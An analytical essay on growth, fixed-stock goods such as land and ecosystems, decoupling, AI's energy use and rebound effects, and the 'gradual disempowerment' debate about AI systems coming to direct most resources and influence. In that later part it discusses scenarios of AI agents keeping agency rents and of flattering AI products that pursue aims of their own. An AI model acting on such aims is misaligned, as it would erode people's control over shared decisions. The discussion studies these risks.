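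Knoll, Schularick and Steger (2017), in *No Price Like Home*, traced house prices in 14 advanced economies back as far as 1870. After inflation, the average house price rose 3.3-fold between 1950 and 2012, while construction costs rose only 1.5-fold. Few countries have direct records of residential land prices, so Knoll and colleagues inferred land prices from house prices and construction costs. If land makes up half the value of a house, land prices must have risen about 7.5-fold, which accounts for 84 per cent of the increase in house prices. The figure is 76 per cent if land's share is a quarter and 92 per cent if it is three-quarters. The price of farmland also more than doubled after 1900, so cities alone don't explain the rise in land prices.

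The earlier history fits Ricardo's theory less well. Residential land prices stayed roughly level before the First World War, even though populations and incomes were growing. Prices fell between the wars and regained their pre-1913 level only in the 1970s, so part of the 7.5-fold rise was a recovery from a low starting point. Railways and steamships may explain why prices stayed level in the early period, since they increased the supply of usable land by bringing distant land within reach. Growth raises land prices reliably only once the supply of usable land stops expanding in this way or rules prevent building on the newly reachable land.

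Expensive land also makes a country look richer. When a playing field doubles in price, measured wealth rises although nobody has built anything, and the owner gives up twice as much each year by keeping it as a playing field.

### Farmland that higher yields can spare

Better technology, by contrast, can reduce the land that production needs. If crop yields double while demand for food rises by half, farmers can feed everyone from three-quarters of the old area. The remaining quarter could go back to forest or marsh. This effect, called land sparing, is the best reason to think that growth could relieve pressure on a fixed stock. It matters a great deal for wildlife because food production is the largest cause of biodiversity loss on land, according to HM Treasury's *The Economics of Biodiversity* (2021), a review led by the economist Partha Dasgupta.

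Sparing land requires yields to grow faster than demand, but higher yields can raise demand by making food cheaper. They also make each hectare more profitable. A region that sells to the world market can increase its output without lowering the price much, so its farmers may respond to better seeds by clearing more forest. The world can still need less farmland overall, but the cleared forest may be worth more than the pasture abandoned elsewhere.

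Rich countries farm less land than they used to. Dancer and colleagues, quoted by Parrique, say this is partly because land-intensive production has moved to middle-income exporters. Their data count only the fields and pastures inside each country's borders, so a country can appear to spare land by importing its beef. *Nature as an asset*, from Dasgupta's work, cites an estimate that tropical deforestation accounts for about a sixth of the carbon footprint of the average European Union diet.

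### Natural capital

Economists call ecosystems natural capital because, like factories, they are assets that yield something every year. The Dasgupta Review compares natural capital with produced capital, such as roads and machines, and human capital, such as health and skills. Between 1992 and 2014, produced capital per person doubled worldwide and human capital per person rose by about 13 per cent, while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40 per cent. World population grew by about a third over the same years, so the total stock of natural capital fell by roughly a fifth. The rest of the decline per person came from dividing that stock among more people.

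These estimates require valuing things that have no market price, and HM Treasury acknowledges significant problems in measuring natural capital. Still, the pattern resembles the recommender example, where only the attributes in the proxy grew. GDP, for example, includes a sawmill's output but does not subtract the value of the forest cut down to supply it.

Whether people gained overall depends again on the elasticity of substitution. If machines can replace everything that forests and soils do, doubling the machines may be ample compensation. Dasgupta argues that economies exist inside nature and can't fully replace it. Some ecosystems also have tipping points, beyond which restoring them is very expensive or impossible. A forest like this can decline further than its owner may realise, and money that arrives later may not be enough to restore it.

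Part of the problem is a missing payment, as in the marsh example. The Royal Society's *The Economics of Biodiversity*, in its account of the review, points out that ships and fishing fleets use the high seas without paying for them. Governments make matters worse by subsidising activities that damage nature, as the town council would if it paid the owner to drain the marsh. These subsidies cost $4 trillion to $6 trillion a year, or 5 to 7 per cent of world GDP.

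The review often favours limiting quantities over setting prices when damage is uncertain. If a regulator charges too little for each hectare of marsh drained, developers may push the ecosystem past a tipping point before anyone corrects the charge. If the regulator instead limits how many hectares can be drained, a mistake about costs makes building more expensive but leaves the remaining marsh in place.

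### How far pressure has come apart from output

Planetary boundaries are scientists' estimates of how much human pressure the Earth system can safely take. There are nine, each for a process such as climate change, land conversion or nutrient pollution. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research judged in its 2025 *Planetary Health Check*, which Parrique quotes, that humanity had crossed seven of them and that pressure was increasing on all seven. Crossing a boundary raises the risk of serious change, which may take decades to appear.

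The University of Oxford's *As global economy doubles in two decades* describes a broader set of indicators by Andrew Fanning and Kate Raworth, covering 2000 to 2022, when world output more than doubled. Parrique reports that median overshoot rose from 75 to 96 per cent. If that means pressure rose from 1.75 to 1.96 times the safe level, the increase was only 12 per cent, far less than the growth in output. Each dollar of output did much less damage, but total damage kept rising.

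Economists speak of relative decoupling when environmental pressure grows more slowly than GDP, and of absolute decoupling when pressure falls while GDP grows. China is a case of relative decoupling. Its consumption-based carbon emissions rose 24 per cent between 2015 and 2023 while its economy grew by more than 50 per cent, according to e-mc2.gr's *Economic growth no longer linked to carbon emissions*. In the European Union, net greenhouse-gas emissions in 2023 were 37 per cent below their 1990 level and GDP was about 70 per cent higher, according to the World Economic Forum's *How ‘crocodile economics’ is proving growth and climate action can thrive together* (2025).

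Results can also depend on where researchers count emissions. Territorial accounts assign the emissions from making a tonne of steel to the country that produces it, while consumption-based accounts assign them to the country that uses it. To do this, consumption-based accounts subtract the emissions embodied in a country's exports and add those embodied in its imports. If a country closes its steelworks and imports steel instead, its territorial emissions can fall while its consumption-based emissions hardly change.

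The consumption-based evidence on carbon is now fairly encouraging. *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), by the British think tank ECIU, shows that decoupling has spread to more countries and that this result holds when the period is changed. Euronews (2025) reports that countries with 46 per cent of world GDP achieved absolute decoupling between 2015 and 2023, and countries with 92 per cent achieved at least relative decoupling. But National Sustainability News' *Global economy decouples emissions from growth* reports that world emissions are still rising, though far more slowly than a decade ago.

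Results are less favourable on wider measures of environmental pressure. *Multiple satisfier pathways to human well-being and their environmental footprints* (Berthet, Banke and colleagues, 2026) sorts 173 countries into groups by how they meet people's needs. No group achieved absolute decoupling of growth from environmental pressure over two decades, although group averages can hide individual countries that did.

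Even absolute decoupling can be too slow for a pollutant that accumulates. If carbon dioxide emissions in high-income countries kept falling at their recent 0.8 per cent a year indefinitely, their future emissions would total 125 years' worth at today's level. With an 8 per cent annual fall, the total would be 12.5 years' worth. Vogel and Hickel's *Is green growth happening?* compared the cuts that high-income countries had achieved with those that the Paris Agreement on climate change requires. According to the University of Leeds, they concluded that green growth was out of reach for these countries. That conclusion depends on how they divide the remaining carbon budget between countries, and countries may be able to decarbonise faster than they have so far.

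### Burn-Murdoch and Parrique on the same evidence

In his June 2026 column *The shrinking arguments for degrowth*, John Burn-Murdoch, the *Financial Times*'s chief data reporter, used the preprint by Dancer and colleagues to argue for growth. He accepted that growth used to bring more pollution and material use, but argued that this link had since broken in a growing number of countries, largely because of regulation "hand-in-hand with growth", and that pollution was now falling worldwide. He also pointed to solar power and batteries, which have made fortunes for their producers while reducing emissions and bringing electricity to poor countries.

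These details of the column come from Parrique's reply, which goes through the preprint's nine indicators one by one. Five of them fell in absolute terms in high-income countries: carbon dioxide, sulphur dioxide, phosphorus, agricultural land and the catch of wild fish. He accepts the fall in sulphur dioxide as a real success but disputes how much the other four show.

The wild catch fell by over 40 per cent between the mid-1980s and 2022, but people replaced much of it with farmed fish. Parrique adds that the wild fish are largely gone. Phosphorus use fell mainly because earlier applications had left a reserve in the soil. Material use is still about 24 tonnes per person a year, well above the 8 to 14 tonnes the preprint gives as sustainable.

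Losses of vertebrates in Latin America slowed while the economy grew. Dancer and colleagues explain this by there being fewer animals left to lose, so the slowdown need not mean that growth had decoupled from wildlife loss. In the degradation result, too, a good stops declining when it reaches its floor. Anyone who uses a falling rate of damage as evidence of protection therefore needs to check how much of the good remains.

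Parrique is right that pollution in general is not falling worldwide, and the preprint describes its support for green growth as mixed. Some of his other arguments are weaker. He cites research that 60 per cent of reductions in fossil-fuel emissions between 1820 and 2022 happened during recessions. But for most of that period, no government was trying to cut carbon and no cheap replacement for coal existed, so the figure is weak evidence of what policy can do now. He also treats the idea that producing more could reduce environmental impact as nonsense. But a country that closes a coal plant and generates more electricity from solar panels does reduce its impact, at least for carbon.

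Burn-Murdoch's case is strongest where a clean substitute exists and someone has a reason to adopt it. It doesn't apply to a good like the marsh, because a warehouse built more cleanly still takes up the same land.

### What AI adds

AI uses resources directly, including electricity and water for data centres and minerals for chips, and it could add to the pressure on land and ecosystems by speeding up growth in the rest of the economy. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that both effects will be harmful if the economy that develops AI aims at endless growth. They write from the perspective of post-growth economics, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries. If AI brings explosive growth, they expect the increase in production to outweigh any improvement in efficiency.

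They also claim that developing advanced AI in such an economy would amount to training it to pursue exponential growth. They give no evidence that an AI system adopts the aims of the economy in which it is developed. The environmental argument holds without this claim, since a firm that tells its AI to maximise output will use more land and water whether or not the AI itself aims to increase GDP.

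The contrary view is that AI will more than make up for the resources it uses, for example by making factories more efficient, raising crop yields or cutting the cost of clean energy. Most researchers seem to lean this way. In a review that O'Neill and colleagues cite, over 80 per cent of studies presented AI's environmental effects as positive. O'Neill and colleagues object that most of those studies examined particular applications and ignored effects on the wider economy. They also argue that the technology needed to address climate change already exists, and that the problem persists for political and economic reasons.

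Much of the disagreement is about the rebound effect. When something becomes more efficient, it becomes cheaper to use, so people use more of it, which cancels some of the saving. Suppose a new chip halves the electricity an AI system needs to answer a question. The table shows how much electricity people then use for AI, with usage before the chip set to 1. The result depends on how strongly demand responds to price and on how much of the total cost was electricity.

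| Rise in use for each 1 per cent fall in price | Electricity is the whole cost | Electricity is a fifth of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 1 per cent | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 per cent | 1.41 | 0.59 |

In the last row of the middle column, efficiency increases total use, a result known as the Jevons paradox. In the right-hand column, the price falls by only a tenth, so most of the saving remains. Efficiency alone therefore rarely raises total use unless the resource is a large part of the cost. A wider rebound can follow when people spend the money they save on other things, or when AI makes the whole economy grow faster. This wider rebound concerns O'Neill and colleagues most, and it is much harder to measure.

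The trends they compiled show that computing capacity has so far grown faster than energy efficiency. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubled about every 23 months between 2016 and 2024, but the computing capacity of installed chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier, doubled about every 10 months between 2019 and 2024. Together, these trends imply that the electricity needed to run the chips at full capacity grew by about 60 per cent a year. This estimate is rough because the average chip is less efficient than the best one and chips don't always run at full capacity. It also doesn't measure the rebound effect, since demand for AI would have grown even without more efficient chips.

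Data centres' share of electricity use may be small now but can grow quickly. If they used 1 per cent of a country's electricity and their demand grew by 60 per cent a year, they would use about 10 per cent after five years, assuming other demand stayed the same. National shares can also hide local effects. A data centre may take a large part of one river's summer flow even if it uses a negligible part of the country's water.

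O'Neill and colleagues propose physical caps on energy or material use, including "compute budgets" and limits on data-centre energy. They also propose taxes that charge users for environmental damage. A cap prevents rebound in the resource it covers. If data-centre electricity were held constant and chips kept improving as fast as they did up to 2024, AI developers could still increase their computation by about 44 per cent a year. They would have a strong reason to improve efficiency because that would be their only way to expand.

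A cap on one industry or country can push demand elsewhere, so protecting the river requires a limit on everyone who draws water from it. O'Neill and colleagues also want AI to satisfice, which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any one objective to an extreme. Satisficing resembles the fixed target of 60 units a week, and it has the same weakness if a system tries to make its success as certain as possible.

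A cap on total damage can also stay fixed as output grows, whereas the rule that kept diversity at 5 in the recommender example had to become more generous as the budget grew. If the town protects its last ten hectares of marsh, the same ten hectares are enough at any level of output. But growth makes the cap more expensive to keep. An exemption for one hectare was worth nothing to the owner before warehouse rents doubled, $8,000 a year afterwards, and $88,000 a year once rents had risen tenfold. The owner can afford to spend almost that much every year persuading the council to grant one.

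## Whether political influence can grow with the economy

A marsh owner who spends tens of thousands of dollars a year lobbying the council is buying a larger say in what the town allows. Even if the residents grow richer over the same years, any increase in the owner's say reduces theirs.

To direct resources is to decide what happens to them, regardless of who legally owns them. Suppose people direct 90 of the 100 units of resources an economy uses each year, and AI systems direct the other 10. If the human part grows tenfold and the AI part a thousandfold, people direct 900 units and AI systems 10,000. People direct ten times as many resources as before, but their share has fallen from 90 per cent to 8.3 per cent (900/10,900).

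People's share depends only on how fast their resources grow relative to the AI systems'. If people's resources had grown a thousandfold and the AI systems' a hundred-thousandfold, people would be much richer still, but their share would again be 8.3 per cent. A modest gap in growth rates also has large effects over time. If people's resources grow at 5 per cent a year and the AI systems' at 15 per cent, people's share falls to 50 per cent after about 24 years, when they are more than three times as rich as at the start.

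Control of resources is only a rough guide to influence. Lobbying might have diminishing returns, as when a council hears the same message for the tenth time. Alternatively, the biggest spender might win nearly every dispute. The table uses the same numbers to compare three simple rules for how resources translate into influence.

| Influence is proportional to | People's share at first | People's share after growth |
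|---|---|---|
| the square root of resources | 75% | 23% |
| resources | 90% | 8.3% |
| the square of resources | 99% | 0.8% |

An election in which only people vote breaks this link, since people hold all the votes regardless of wealth. AI-directed spending could still affect which candidates they hear about and what they believe.

### Competing for position

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called goods like this positional goods. Some are physically scarce, such as a house with a view. Others depend on how one person's holding compares with everyone else's, such as a degree that puts its holder ahead of other job applicants. Hirsch compared competition for positional goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

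Growth can therefore raise what people spend on influence without giving them more of it. Suppose the residents and the factory each spend $10,000 on lawyers and scientists for a hearing about the discharge permit. Years later, each spends $100,000. If the advantage goes to the side that spends more, neither has gained it, but together they now spend $200,000 instead of $20,000. If the residents spent the extra $90,000 on something they enjoyed instead, the factory would have the advantage.

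### Christiano and Hanson on the cost of delegating

Christiano distinguished wealth from influence in a reply to Carlier and Davidson, quoted in their *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (2020). He wrote that AI probably still increases people's absolute wealth, but that "we care about our fraction of influence over the future". He compared AI's effect to that of China's rise, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. A war with AI systems or a race for scarce resources could likewise leave people worse off in absolute terms.

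Carlier and Davidson were unsure why the fraction should matter more than the total. The answer seems to depend on what people use influence for. A family that wants medicine needs enough money to buy it, however much anyone else has. But a town can't both grant and refuse a discharge permit. When a decision can have only one outcome, having influence means prevailing over people who want a different one.

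The exchange began when the economist Robin Hanson objected to Christiano's scenario in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He read the scenario as a claim about what people lose by delegating. Economists study delegation as a relationship between a principal, such as a landowner, and an agent, such as an estate manager. The principal can't fully observe what the agent knows or does, and the agent can use this to collect an *agency rent*, a gain beyond the pay the job would otherwise require.

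Hanson thinks people's losses to their agents probably grow in proportion to the activity. If people get twice as much done, they lose about twice as much, so they still gain overall. He adds that agents in the standard models are already perfectly rational, and their rents are typically modest. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch, for example, would do worse by choosing advisers from a cleverer group.

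The economic models are weaker evidence than this suggests. Carlier and Davidson consulted several contract theorists and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts enforce contracts. Hanson replied in the comments that he had claimed only that the burden of proof falls on anyone who thinks AI is radically different from ordinary delegation. He added that critics can complain about unproven assumptions in any theory. His position is a reasonable starting point for estimating agency losses.

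But people's share of wealth can fall even without unusual losses. Suppose AI systems always keep 10 of every 100 units of income as agency rent and people receive the other 90. If people save a tenth of their income and the AI systems save everything, people add 9 units to their capital each year and the AI systems add 10. The AI systems then acquire over half of all new capital, although delegation never costs people more than a tenth of income. Hanson acknowledges that paid AI systems could save their income and eventually control most capital, which he calls a well-known concern that differs from Christiano's.

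The example requires AI systems to collect rents and keep them, and neither is certain. Copies of an AI system could compete for the same work and bid the rent down towards zero. Carlier and Davidson also note that a system may have no way to keep a rent if its operator switches it off after each task.

Christiano replied to the story of the child monarch that the danger comes from a neighbouring kingdom. When the neighbouring king acquires much cleverer advisers, competition between the kingdoms becomes too complex for a child to follow, so the child has to hand more and more decisions to advisers too.

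### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this kind of competition to the whole of society. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees it. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also serve people as a side effect of depending on them. Firms pay wages because they need workers, and workers' spending influences what firms produce. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is now about 70 per cent.

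States also depend on people. They need taxpayers, so they have reason to educate people and keep them productive. They also need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising.

AI could replace people in all of these roles, and competition would push firms and governments to let it. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human soldiers may lose a war. Workers have little leverage in a strike if nobody needs their labor. Once a state gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits and relies on automated police, it has less reason to satisfy its citizens and less to fear from them.

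Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one system spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion. A government might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens who once funded the state would then depend on it, giving it economic power over them.

The paper distinguishes two outcomes. Under *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable, perhaps very rich, but lose influence over what the economy does. Under *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Rising wages would not rule out either outcome. In a simplified model in the paper, wages grow for a while as automation advances, then collapse before automation is complete.

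All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power. Everyone involved could be responding sensibly to local incentives, as the marsh owner did when warehouse rents doubled.

### What votes and oil show about the premise

The argument depends on the historical claim that institutions have served people partly because the institutions needed them, and on the prediction that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them. History is better evidence for the claim than for the prediction.

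Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites in countries such as Britain gave more people the vote to prevent revolution. Handouts alone would not have been enough, because elites could stop paying once the threat of revolt had passed. Extending the vote made the promise of redistribution believable because it changed who would make future decisions. On this account, people won the vote because they were able to revolt, and automated surveillance and policing would weaken that ability.

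Lizzeri and Persico (2004) explain the same reforms differently in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* They argue that many members of the British elite wanted a wider electorate because it would push politicians towards public services, such as sanitation, and away from favours for a few. If they are right, people can gain influence without threatening anyone. But those elites lived in the same cities as the people they enfranchised and had reason to fear the same diseases.

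A state that depends on its people can also respond by controlling them instead of serving them. Kulveit and colleagues list mass schooling among the benefits that citizens gained from being needed by the state. But they cite Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), which finds that governments expanded primary schools after civil conflicts to teach obedience.

States funded by oil are the closest existing case to a state funded by AI profits. Political scientists call them *rentier states* because their income comes from owning a resource rather than from taxing citizens' work. The essay collection *Intelligence Curse* bases its argument on this comparison, warning that advanced AI will remove powerful actors' incentive to invest in ordinary people.

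Research on oil and democracy is divided. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. It suggested that oil money lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) compared countries with their own past, using data going back to the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them more authoritarian. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) replied that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of revenue that had previously gone to foreign oil companies.

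Norway was already a stable democracy when it found its first large oil field in 1969, and it has stayed one. This suggests that the institutions a state has when oil money arrives matter a great deal. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians as soldiers, officials and workers. A state that could automate those roles would need its citizens less than any oil state has, so the evidence from oil states could understate the danger. That evidence supports the view that governments respond to citizens partly because they depend on them, but it doesn't show how responsive they would remain if that dependence ended completely.

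### If people own the machines

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who wrote the earlier study with Carlier, disputes the economic part of the argument. He accepts that people will no longer earn wages but argues that some will own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do, competition among copies may drive those wages down to the cost of running the system, or governments can tax them.

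In the 10,900-unit example, a 50 per cent tax on the AI-directed part would raise the share that people direct from 8.3 to 54 per cent, if they directed what they received. Restoring the original 90 per cent would take a tax of 89 per cent. Either rate requires a government that people can still influence, so the tax can more easily help people keep political power than make up for its loss.

Ownership also protects some people far better than others. Suppose a thousand people share the original 90 units equally and ten of them own all the AI systems, which act faithfully for their owners. Humanity as a whole directs every unit both before and after growth. But the share directed by the other 990 people falls from 89 to 8.2 per cent, almost the same fall as when the AI systems acted for themselves. Davidson accepts this. He expects extreme concentration of power among people, and thinks it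 roughly ten times more likely than a world where alignment succeeds but everyone loses power anyway. Both are guesses from what he calls rough notes.

Growth does not necessarily change how wealth is divided among people who already own capital. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that everyone will have similarly good AI investment advice and therefore earn the same return. All fortunes would then grow at the same rate, so today's inequality would continue indefinitely, and people who own no capital would earn no return.

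Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* also reply that people can be secure without being powerful. A pensioner lives on savings and trades with younger workers, and the law protects her from neighbours who could overpower her. In the same way, people could live well from the land and shares they own in a world that AI systems dominate. Becoming a small part of the economy could even make them safer, because the powerful would gain little by robbing them.

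The English landed aristocracy is a mixed precedent. Kulveit and colleagues cite AI researcher Beren Millidge's point that aristocrats lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting from a strong position. Yet many of their descendants remained rich and gained medicine and comforts that no eighteenth-century duke could buy, although they lived under laws that other people had strong reasons of their own to defend.

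Most people have never had personal influence on that scale. One voter almost never decides an election, one shopper doesn't move a price, and technology changes whether or not any one person agrees to it. If AI researchers replaced human researchers, the typical person's power over science would stay close to zero. This is a good reason to doubt that people would feel the loss as strongly as the word "disempowerment" suggests.

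Still, people benefit from the influence of groups they belong to. A factory can easily replace one worker but not all of them at once, so a strike can win higher pay for every worker. Even a person with no measurable influence of their own could therefore lose a great deal if workers, taxpayers or voters lost their influence as a group.

### Handing decisions to AI that serves people

Davidson also objects to counting every decision that AI makes as a loss. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so it could be a grave mistake to refuse help from AI systems that are better at deciding and want what people want. He compares leaving major decisions to people when such systems exist with leaving them to a ten-year-old.

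A resident who hires an excellent lawyer for the permit hearing controls fewer of the details but is more likely to get the river she wants. If the AI systems that direct 10,000 units use them as people would want, people's real influence is much greater than 8.3 per cent.

A lawyer increases a client's influence because the client can judge the outcome and dismiss a lawyer who serves her badly. Kulveit and colleagues worry that human review of AI decisions might depend on more AI. Dismissing an AI system could also put people at too great a disadvantage if their rivals kept theirs. Davidson answers that truthful AI advisers would warn people about this in time to coordinate, particularly since only a few governments and companies would need to agree.

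He finds another version of the problem more convincing. In it, perhaps twenty leading companies sell AI systems that do not seek power but flatter their users and pursue some aims of their own. Customers who gain an advantage from these products adopt beliefs that justify using them, and dismiss the more truthful systems as biased. Truthful advice would still be available, but too few people would want it.

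### Which parts of agency are shares

Influence over joint decisions is only one part of being able to direct one's own life. The parts respond to growth in different ways.

| Part of agency | Does more for one person mean less for others? | What growth can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of one's vote | Yes | Nothing directly |
| Share of resources | Yes | Raise or lower it, depending on who gains |
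| Legal rights, such as a fair trial | No | Pay for courts and lawyers |
| Exit, the ability to leave | Mostly no | Pay for the move |
| Veto over what affects oneself | Mostly no | Pay to enforce it |

A society can therefore guarantee some kinds of agency to everyone, however small each person's share of influence becomes. Growth makes many of these guarantees easier to fund. If courts, legal aid and a minimum income cost 9 units a year, they take 9 per cent of an economy of 100 units but less than 0.1 per cent of an economy of 10,900. Growth helps less with guarantees that involve a fixed-stock good. An income that buys plenty of manufactured goods may not cover rent if AI firms have bid up the price of land.

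How much the right to leave helps a resident depends on the best place she could move to. She can move away from the river, but she gains little if the same firm runs the next town. Some people can also leave more easily than others, and if the richer residents leave, the town may be weaker for those who stay.

A veto can block a change but can't start one. If every household downstream can refuse new discharges, a clean river stays clean. If the river is already filthy and the factory also has a veto, the factory can block the clean-up. If people can sell their vetoes, one household may also accept a payment much smaller than the harm its neighbours will suffer.

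### What would enforce the guarantees

In the English text of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, the British Crown guaranteed Māori possession of their lands. In 1863, after the balance of power had shifted, the colonial parliament passed a law that allowed the government to confiscate Māori land. New Zealand governments have paid compensation since the 1990s, but it covers only a small part of the loss. The written promise gave later generations a legal claim, but it did not protect the people who first received it.

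A guarantee holds more firmly if breaking it would hurt those with the power to break it. Hanson has argued elsewhere that robots might respect people's property because they would need the same laws to keep peace among themselves. This is plausible if one body of law covers everyone and an attack on any owner alarms the rest. But powerful groups have often protected their own property without extending that protection to others. Slave-owning societies, for example, enforced property law carefully among citizens while denying enslaved people any property.

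Guarantees could also depend on the people or machines that carry out orders. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and designers could build AI police to refuse unlawful orders too. AI police might refuse more reliably than frightened recruits, but the protection would then depend on who can retrain the police, so no single office should control both the training and the orders.

Rights can survive without bargaining power. Many societies protect children and severely disabled people who can neither work nor fight. But these people have relatives who vote, and everyone has been a child and almost anyone might become disabled. AI systems would not have these reasons to protect people, so their designers would need to have made them care about people without expecting anything in return.

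People can get guarantees most easily while others still depend on their work. The residents have more power over the discharge permit while the factory employs them than they will after it automates. If they want a legal limit on discharges, an independent inspector and the right to sue, they should ask while they still have that power.

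## Who keeps the gains when agents can be copied quickly

In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that higher production makes people richer only for a while. After better harvests, families can feed more children, and the larger population eventually brings each person's share back to its earlier level. Human incomes stopped following this pattern about two centuries ago. An economy of AI agents could return to it, because a firm can copy software far faster than parents can raise children, and the copies could use up income that might have paid for a cleaner river.

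### Where the surplus goes

Suppose all agents do the same work and share a resource in fixed supply, such as land. When N agents are already running, one more adds A/√N a day to output, where A measures productivity. Each new agent adds less than the last because more of them share the same land. In a competitive market, each agent also earns A/√N a day. If the agents are programs that receive no wage, the firm that runs them receives this amount for each copy.

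An agent costs c a day in hardware and electricity. While agents earn more than c, somebody can profit by running another, so copying continues until each agent's daily earnings, A/√N, fall to c, which happens when N = (A/c)². The agents' contributions add up to a total output of about 2A√N. Agents earn half of this, and landowners collect the other half as rent. Nothing is left over because, as Trammell and Korinek (2020) explain in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, if doubling every input doubles output, and owners are paid for each unit of an input what one more unit would add, the payments add up to exactly the total output.

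The table starts with a productivity of 100 and a running cost of 10.

| | Agents | Earnings per agent | Earnings of all agents | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 100 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A = 200, before any copying | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A = 200, after copying | 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Doubling productivity doubles each agent's earnings at first. Copying then brings earnings back down to 10 and leaves four times as many agents. Rent also quadruples. The agents spend everything they earn on keeping themselves running, so only the landowners have money to spare for the river.

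People who compete with the agents for work can earn no more than a copy does. If a person needs 8 a day to live, a wage of 10 is enough. If cheaper hardware then halves c, the wage falls to 5 and people can't live on it, even though rent has risen to 8,000.

The even split between agents and landowners is specific to this formula. Trammell and Korinek show that when inputs can't easily replace each other, the share of income that goes to the slowest-growing input approaches 100 per cent. Owners of land or energy might then receive nearly all income. But the scarce input could also be human labour, if machines still couldn't do some essential work. The models they survey therefore include futures where wages fall almost to zero, where wages are very high but a negligible share of output, and where wages rise faster than output.

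Wages may also rise before they fall, as they do in Kulveit and colleagues' model. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson explains that this can happen because machines at first make human workers more valuable in the jobs that remain, and later can take over those jobs as well. Rising wages in one decade would therefore be weak evidence about wages in the next.

### How people escaped

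Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested Malthus's theory with data for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. If he was right, better technology should have made populations denser without making people richer. They used the number of years since each country's people took up farming as a stand-in for technology, because early farmers got a head start in areas such as writing and transport. They also used the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that people could have domesticated to check whether earlier farming caused higher density.

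In 1500, among the 31 countries with income data, a 1 per cent longer history of farming was associated with 1.34 per cent higher population density but only 0.16 per cent higher income per person. The income effect was not statistically significant. Land that was 1 per cent more productive supported a population about 0.58 per cent denser, with incomes only 0.04 per cent higher.

The evidence on income is thinner than the evidence on density. With so few countries, the estimate of 0.16 has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 in either direction, and Ashraf and Galor could not run the domestication check on income. When they gave more weight to countries with larger populations or more frequent income data, technology had a small, weakly significant effect on income in the year 1000. But its effect on density was several times larger throughout, as Malthus's theory predicts.

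Their model also helps explain the escape. People spend a fraction γ of their income on children, and raising each child costs ρ. Every child in the model has a single parent, so the population is stable when each adult has one surviving child, which happens at an income of ρ/γ. Technology doesn't appear in that formula, so lasting growth in income requires children to become more expensive or people to spend a smaller share of their income on them.

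Something like this happened in the demographic transition. As countries industrialised, death rates fell, and birth rates fell later. Parents had fewer children and spent more on each, partly because schooling had become more valuable and partly because higher wages made a parent's time more expensive. Income per person has since risen about tenfold.

Software may not have this way out. A copy of a trained agent needs no childhood or schooling, and its cost falls as hardware improves. The people who decide whether to make copies may care only about the return, and if so, they could spend everything an agent earns on making more agents. In the formula, that means a falling ρ and a γ close to 1, so income settles near the cost of another agent.

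Copying is also much faster than childbirth. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group whose families averaged nine children for a century. With thirty-year generations and no early deaths, a population with families that size would grow by about 5 per cent a year. In the square-root model, the population has to grow about twice as fast as productivity to hold earnings down, so even families this large couldn't do so if productivity grew by more than 2.5 per cent a year. If the number of agents could double every year, productivity would have to grow by more than 41 per cent a year for earnings to rise.

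### The copied lawyer

Hanson's essay is about uploads, computer models of particular people's brains that behave as those people would. His main example is an upload who practises contract law and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She may agree if the copy would earn enough to find its life worth living. If wages are well above that level, the copy could borrow the money for its own brain and body and repay it from its earnings.

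An upload who reasons like this keeps agreeing to be copied until wages fall to the lowest income she would accept. Even a few such lawyers would bring wages across the profession close to that level. Many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers had risen, and a large fraction of those still working could be copies of one person.

Hanson returned to the idea in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls uploads "ems". He told Gizmodo, in *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*, that the wage for a job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus each copy's share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. The training share soon becomes trivial as the number of copies grows. If training costs $1 million, each copy's share is $100 with 10,000 copies and $1 with a million.

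A review on Econlib welcomed the book but called some of its claims overconfident. The prediction about wages is one of the safer ones, because it depends only on supply and demand and on copies good enough to do the job, whether or not they are made from brain scans.

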